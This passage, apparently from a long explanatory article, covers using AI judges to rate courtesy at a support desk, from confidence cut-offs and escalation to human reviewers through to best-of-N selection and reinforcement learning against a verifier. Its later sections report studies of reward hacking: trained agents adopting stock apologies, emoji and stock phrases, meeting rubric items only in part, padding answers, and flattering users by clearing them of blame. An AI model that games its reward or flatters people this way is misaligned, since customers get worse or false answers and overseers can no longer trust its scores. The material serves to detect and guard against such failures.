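| 0.85 | 300 | 25 (8.3%) | 10.8% |

The desk would use a cut-off of 0.90, because at 0.85 the true disagreement rate could easily be above 10%, even though the observed rate is only 8.3%. The bound makes a large difference in practice. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the full method met the target in 91% of trials, while choosing GPT-4's cut-off from the observed rate alone met it in 48%.

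If a model's confidence in a case is below the cut-off, the case goes to a stronger model with its own cut-off. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and the support desk could send the case to a person. With a target of 85% agreement on Chatbot Arena comparisons, the models gave a verdict on 63% of pairs. At 95% agreement on summaries, they gave a verdict on only 29%. The models were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current ones would probably give verdicts on more cases.

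The method guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the judge's verdicts will match the human labels on at least the target share of the cases it decides. This assumes that the labelled and future cases are random draws from the same source. The method also worked when the labelled and future replies came from different chatbots, which is encouraging, but changing the chatbot is a milder change than replacing the judge.

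The guarantee can be worthless for a rare fault, because the judge that never flags anything could meet a 90% target at this desk without finding one rude reply. *Trust or Escalate* avoided this problem by testing comparisons, in which neither answer was rare. A desk that applies the method to single conversations should set separate targets for flags and passes.

### Two cut-offs: flag, pass or ask

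Kiyani and colleagues control wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Their system accepts an output when a weaker verifier's score is high, rejects it when the score is low, and sends it to a stronger verifier when the score is in between. They prove that if the scores are calibrated probabilities, some rule with two cut-offs gives the best trade-off between mistakes and use of the stronger verifier.

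The desk can find its cut-offs by adding the price of a reading to its earlier cost rule. If a conversation has probability p of being discourteous, passing it unread costs $10 × p on average, and flagging it unread costs $4 × (1 − p) on average. A person should read the conversation if a reading costs less than both. The table applies this rule to the changed judge's scores.

| Rudeness score | Conversations a week | Discourteous | Cheaper unread decision | If a wrongful flag costs $8 |
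|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or above | 1,000 | 80% | $0.80 | $1.60 |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 480 | 50% | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.40 to 0.45 | 520 | 31% | $2.77 | $3.08 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 1,160 | 14% | $1.38 | $1.38 |
| Below 0.30 | 16,840 | 1.4% | $0.14 | $0.14 |

If a reading costs $1.50, people should read the 1,000 conversations scoring from 0.40 to 0.50. Assuming they decide correctly, the desk would find 75% of discourteous conversations and wrongly flag 1.1% of courteous ones. With a single cut-off of 0.40, it would find just as many but wrongly flag 4.3%. At four minutes per conversation, the reading would take about 67 hours a week. If a wrongful flag costs $8, under the rule people would also read every conversation scoring 0.50 or above, so no flag would count against a worker until someone had checked it.

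Fixed cut-offs become outdated when the judge or the conversations change, so Kiyani and colleagues adjust theirs after each answer from the strong verifier, which at the desk is a reviewer. When the reviewer finds a conversation discourteous, the cut-off for passing becomes stricter if the judge would have passed it and slightly looser if not. The step sizes push the share of discourteous conversations passed unread towards a chosen target. A similar rule controls wrongful flags.

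The system also sends reviewers a small random share of the confident cases, because otherwise nobody would discover the mistakes among them. If reviewers check 5% of these cases, each checked case counts 20 times in the adjustment.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that each error rate stays below its target plus an allowance, whatever order the cases arrive in and however poor the cheap verifier is. The largest part of the allowance is

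√[2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq)],

where N is the number of cases in which that mistake was possible, q is the share of confident cases checked at random, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The desk has 1,600 discourteous conversations a week. With q and δ both at 5%, this part alone is 33 points after one week and still nearly five after a year, despite about 950 random checks a week. Error rates may settle near their targets much sooner, as they did in the paper's experiments, but the guarantee itself would be of little use to the desk in the first few months.

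Those experiments used mathematics problems and small Sudoku puzzles. A system that checked every Sudoku step with the strong verifier solved 44.2% of the puzzles, with an average of 5.3 checks per puzzle. The two-cut-off system solved 43.1% with 2.9 checks, and the weak verifier alone solved 33.6%. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where more scores were inconclusive.

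*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to several cheap verifiers. Each has its own two cut-offs, and the system learns from past results which one to use. With two verifiers, it met a 20% target for each kind of error on four collections of mathematics, logic and trivia questions. Used alone, each verifier missed the target for wrongly accepted answers on all four.

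Part of the improvement came from another signal, the share of five answers to the same question that agreed with one another. That signal would not transfer easily to courtesy, because five courteous replies may have little in common, whereas correct answers to an algebra problem match. On two of the four collections, GPT-4o made the final judgement rather than a program or a person, so the error rates there measure disagreement with another learned verifier.

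### When the answer depends on who is asked

Kiyani and colleagues assume that the strong verifier gives one fixed answer for each case. A program that checks a Sudoku digit does this, but two reviewers may give different answers about the same reply. Their proof makes no assumptions about the stream of cases, so it would probably still hold if each conversation had a reviewer assigned in advance. The guarantee would then limit disagreement only with the assigned reviewer, and a customer or another reviewer might still judge the reply differently.

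Even occasional lapses by reviewers can make a strict target require much more human review. In the earlier example, reviewers each call about 90 of every 1,000 conversations discourteous, including 18 that are courteous. Suppose the desk wants the judge to pass no more than 10% of these 90 unread. Even a perfect judge could not predict which 18 courteous conversations the reviewer would call discourteous. To leave only nine of them unread, the desk would have to send people about half of all courteous conversations, or 9,200 a week.

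The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* suits courtesy better, because it was tested on people's preferences and targets the majority label where several people have judged a case. But it covers agreement only with people like those who supplied the labels, who at the desk are quality staff rather than customers.

People tend to agree less on the cases that a judge model refers to them because its confidence is low. When *Trust or Escalate* collected extra opinions on Chatbot Arena pairs, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on pairs the system had decided, compared with 82% on pairs it had declined. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a 2026 study, reports a similar pattern. Five people labelled each conversation turn, and they were unanimous on only about a quarter of the turns. A language model's binary verdict matched theirs on 93% of the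 unanimous turns, and it matched the most common human answer less often when people disagreed.

Referral is therefore most reliable when the reviewer has evidence the judge lacks, such as the order record or a recording of the call. If a case is hard only because people's tastes differ, the agent's mark depends largely on which reviewer reads the reply.

The desk can ask for more opinions before a flag affects anyone's pay. Reading every referred conversation three times would cost $4.50 per conversation, which is more than the cost rule allows at any score, even with wrongful flags priced at $8. It is cheaper to ask a second and third reviewer only when the first objects. If all three must object independently before the agent loses a mark, that would happen 22% of the time for a reply that 60% of reviewers dislike, and 86% of the time for one that 95% dislike. Replies that reviewers disagree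 about can still be used in a coaching session without reducing the agent's score.

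## When the verifier selects or trains the replies it judges

A desk can also use a verifier's scores to choose among an AI agent's drafts or to train the agent. Either way, customers disproportionately receive replies that the verifier overrates, so its agreement with people on ordinary replies overstates its agreement with them on the replies customers receive. Rescoring the anchor set won't reveal this, because the verifier still scores those old conversations as before.

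### Picking the best of 16 drafts

Suppose the agent writes 16 drafts for each message and the desk sends the one the ranker scores highest. A draft's true courtesy is the average rating a very large panel of reviewers would give it, and its score is true courtesy plus an error. Assume that courtesy and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This ranker picks the more courteous of two random drafts 75% of the time.

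The highest of 16 scores averages 2.50, but the winning draft's true courtesy averages only 1.25, because courtesy and error vary equally and each contributes half of the winning score on average. The ranker overrates 50% of all drafts but 94% of winners. The correlation between score and true courtesy falls from 0.71 across all drafts to 0.48 across winners.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If true quality X and error Z are independent and normal, the expected quality of a reply with score s is

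E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)].

Errors of this kind make scores too high, but selection still helps. The selected draft is 1.25 points more courteous than the average draft, while a perfect ranker's choice would be 1.77 points more courteous.

A blind spot in the ranker can do more damage. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a stock apology. The ranker always places these drafts first, but reviewers find the apology hollow and rate them at −1.

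| Drafts per message | True courtesy of winner, no blind spot | Winners with the stock apology | True courtesy of winner, with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 2% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 8% | 0.59 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 15% | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 28% | 0.63 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 73% | −0.27 |

With the ranker's blind spot, choosing from 16 drafts gives worse replies than choosing from eight, and choosing from 64 gives worse replies than sending a draft at random. A test on 300 ordinary drafts would include only about six that contain the apology, too few to affect the ranker's measured accuracy much.

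Even without a blind spot, a ranker may score replies to different messages well but choose poorly between replies to the same message. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot replies to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across all replies, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Picking the top-scored reply captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

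Ties caused much of the trouble, since GPT-5 gave both replies the same score in about two-thirds of pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two replies directly, it captured 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the same replies separately. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad reply, which inflated both figures, and direct comparison did not help as reliably with four replies. A desk should therefore test its ranker with the format and number of drafts it will use live.

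### Training against the verifier

Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts an agent to make high-scoring replies more likely. A ranker can only choose among drafts the agent already writes, but training can make an apology found in 2% of drafts routine.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then selected or trained replies to score well with a small model. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. The gain in the large model's score followed

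d(α − βd) for selection and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the new mix of replies has moved from the original one. The constants α and β are fitted to each method. For selection from n drafts, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.35 for 16 drafts. The gain from selection peaks at d = α/(2β).

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because with such errors a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the small model had learned from.

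More human labels allow more selection, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain cannot exceed roughly

σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further selection cannot raise this ceiling and may make replies worse. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M. A desk with a few hundred labels should therefore choose from only a few drafts.

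A verifier's agreement with stronger models can deteriorate during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a rubric. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of three stronger models on 83% of rubric items. Of the items that GPT-4o mini newly marked as satisfied during training, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% near the start and 65% by the end.

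With a better verifier, which had agreed with the stronger models on 92% of items, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. But when judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's answers. The rubrics mostly rewarded including particular content, and the trained answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

In about a third of the wrongly credited items, the answer met only one of two requirements. A support agent trained on the item "apologises and explains what went wrong" could similarly learn to apologise without explaining.

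That experiment used only language models as judges and dealt with medicine, but empathy rewards can fail in a similar way. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports that a reward based only on the final empathy score quickly reached its ceiling, and results on held-out conversations then got worse.

Agreement with human labels also poorly predicts how well a verifier will train an agent. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), graded ratings trained better models than true/false verdicts did, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate.

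### Stock warmth, flattery and length

An optimiser can find a verifier's weakness without anyone pointing it out. The software in Wahi's study found keywords that raised its judge's score, and copying them was an easier way to score well than making the work more precise.

Meta had a comparable problem with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, trained partly with reward models. On user conversations, a reward model rated version 12's replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but in a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

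Emoji use had jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team also had to curb stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown". Emoji alone probably don't explain the fall in engagement, since version 11 had raised the same measure by 18.2%. Engagement is not the same as courtesy, but a verifier of tone could easily overvalue emoji and stock phrases as signs of warmth.

The closest evidence to the support desk comes from *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained AI agents to answer questions about a company's referral programme. One version earned extra reward for matching templates of human operators' answers. Excluding ties, a model judging style preferred that version to the final one in 74.2% of comparisons.

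| Live trial, about 3,800 customers each | Style-trained agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human operator | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| Reviewed conversations with a critical error, according to experts | 2.8% | 0.9% |

A conversation can close without the customer's problem being solved, but the experts' reviews support the same conclusion. In offline tests, 23.5% of the style-trained agent's text answers made unsupported claims or broke rules, compared with 8.6% of the final agent's. These faults may explain the trial result better than the agent's manner does. Whatever the cause, the style score did not predict which agent served customers better.

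Flattery is harder to notice, because the recipient may be pleased. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a model using the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. It then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute.

Before training, the model cleared about 34% of the posters whom the forum had judged to be at fault. Training raised this share by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the proportion of simulated users who wanted validation. When none of them wanted it, the model did not change. Across the main training runs, the increase was only slightly smaller for posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) than for those who made no request (13 points).

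The model was still as good at telling who was at fault, but it had become more likely to clear anyone of blame. Standard tests of flattery and empathy did not detect the change. The labels behind the result look sound. Two people checked 150 replies, and the main judge matched them on 97% of the 132 where they agreed.

A support agent trained on customer satisfaction might learn to tell everyone that their failed login was the company's fault. Customers would probably like this, and a judge without the account records could not tell when it was false.

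People do not always prefer flattering replies, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the replies people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average than those they rejected, and often in cases where agreement was appropriate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured vague and jargon-filled replies much more than people did, but favoured agreeable replies about as much. New human labels should therefore help correct a verifier's bias towards vagueness and jargon, but may do little about a preference for flattery that reviewers share.

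Length can also raise a score without helping the reader. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the number of rubric items its medical answers covered. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 10.6% of the time. When the reward also required each sentence to be correct and necessary, that share rose to 68%, and the answers were much shorter. A simple length penalty is less promising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

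### Checking the replies customers now receive

Wan and colleagues found three ways of validating a robot's verifier: checking how well it agrees with human labels, how well the robot it trains performs, and how it behaves when something searches for its errors. A desk that uses a verifier to select or train replies needs all three kinds of evidence.

Reviewers should grade a random sample of the replies that customers now receive. For some of these replies, they should also see a randomly chosen losing draft for the same message and say which of the two is more courteous, without knowing which one won. In the 16-draft example, the large panel would prefer the winner about 86% of the time if the ranker had no blind spot, and about 67% of the time with the stock-apology blind spot. A figure near 50% would mean that selection was not improving courtesy.

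The desk can look for stock phrases without human labels. In the example, the apology appears in 2% of all drafts but 28% of winners. Nie and colleagues compare how often emoji and particular phrases occur in accepted and rejected replies. A difference is a reason to read the replies, but it doesn't prove a fault, because a courteous phrase should win more often.

A second verifier, kept out of selection and training, can check far more replies than people can. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the same test replies every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It also tracks the gap between the two scores and the share of rubric items that only the training judge marks as satisfied. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the second judge's score stalls or falls, the desk should stop training and have people read the latest replies.

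Two verifiers can share a blind spot, so people should also check the second one. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that errors a model had learned against one judge also fooled judges from other families. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of the researchers graded replies from 24 evaluation points during training, and their scores differed from the held-out judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small difference is reassuring, but independent reviewers would be a better check.

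### How often to collect fresh labels

The best evidence comes from Meta's chat models. Nie and colleagues tested reward models on batches of human preferences collected four to six weeks apart, as the chat model changed. The table shows how often a reward model picked the reply that people preferred in live conversations with the AI. Guessing would score 50%.

| Newest batch | Before training on it | After training on it |
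|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 54.6% | 66.9% |

The older reward models did better on saved conversations, at 56% to 62%, and retraining raised this to between 72% and 74%. A reward model could therefore become nearly useless on live conversations within about a month. Courtesy at a support desk may change more slowly, because these raters were judging how engaging a reply was, and both the product and its users were changing. But a desk that retrains its agent every month has no good reason to assume that last month's labels still apply.

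Gao and colleagues estimate the value of fresh labels by dividing the same total amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay constant and the distances d add up across rounds, the final gain increases by

βd log k.

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. More rounds do not remove the optimism that random errors cause, so the desk still needs people to grade the resulting replies.

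The labels also have to cover the new agent's replies. After each training round, the desk should sample its replies, have reviewers label the sample without seeing any scores, and test the verifier on those labels before starting another round.

Reviewers may also find faults that the reward left out. In Stoianov and colleagues' project, professional assessors read 674 of the agent's answers, and the team turned recurring errors into 14 checks, including one for ignoring a customer's frustration. The team kept ten checks that the agent failed often, and significantly more often than human operators did. They added these to the reward, along with a penalty for failing to address the customer's need. This cut the share of text answers with unsupported claims or broken rules from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the agent met customers' needs more often.

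### When selection and training help

Selection works well when answers are either right or wrong and the verifiers are good enough. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined several weak verifiers to choose among a model's repeated answers to mathematics and reasoning problems. Choosing this way improved the success rate of 70B models by 14.5% compared with taking the first answer. Courtesy has no answer key, so this result only indirectly supports using a ranker on tone.

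Human ratings from Meta are more relevant. Before launch, people preferred each new version of the chat model to the last 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward models' estimates were 53.6% to 57.6%. The improvements were real but small, and the reward models overestimated them. The small gains added up, with people preferring version 3 to GPT-4o 37.4% of the time and version 7 to GPT-4o 46.2% of the time. After launch, seven of eight versions increased engagement. Better data and other changes contributed, so the gains were not due to the reward models alone.

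After version 12, Nie and colleagues decided to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, and ideally around 60%. One failed release is weak evidence for an exact limit, so a desk would have to find its own. Their broader approach of making small changes and testing each one on people is sound.

Training can also satisfy human experts when the reward covers more than style. Stoianov and colleagues tested their final agent against the company's existing scripted bot. Experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the bot's, and fewer of the agent's customers came back within 48 hours.

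The support desk could start with four drafts per message. In the example with the stock apology, four drafts give an average courtesy of 0.59, compared with 0.71 at the best number of drafts in the table. The desk should try eight only if reviewers clearly prefer the winning drafts to the losing ones.
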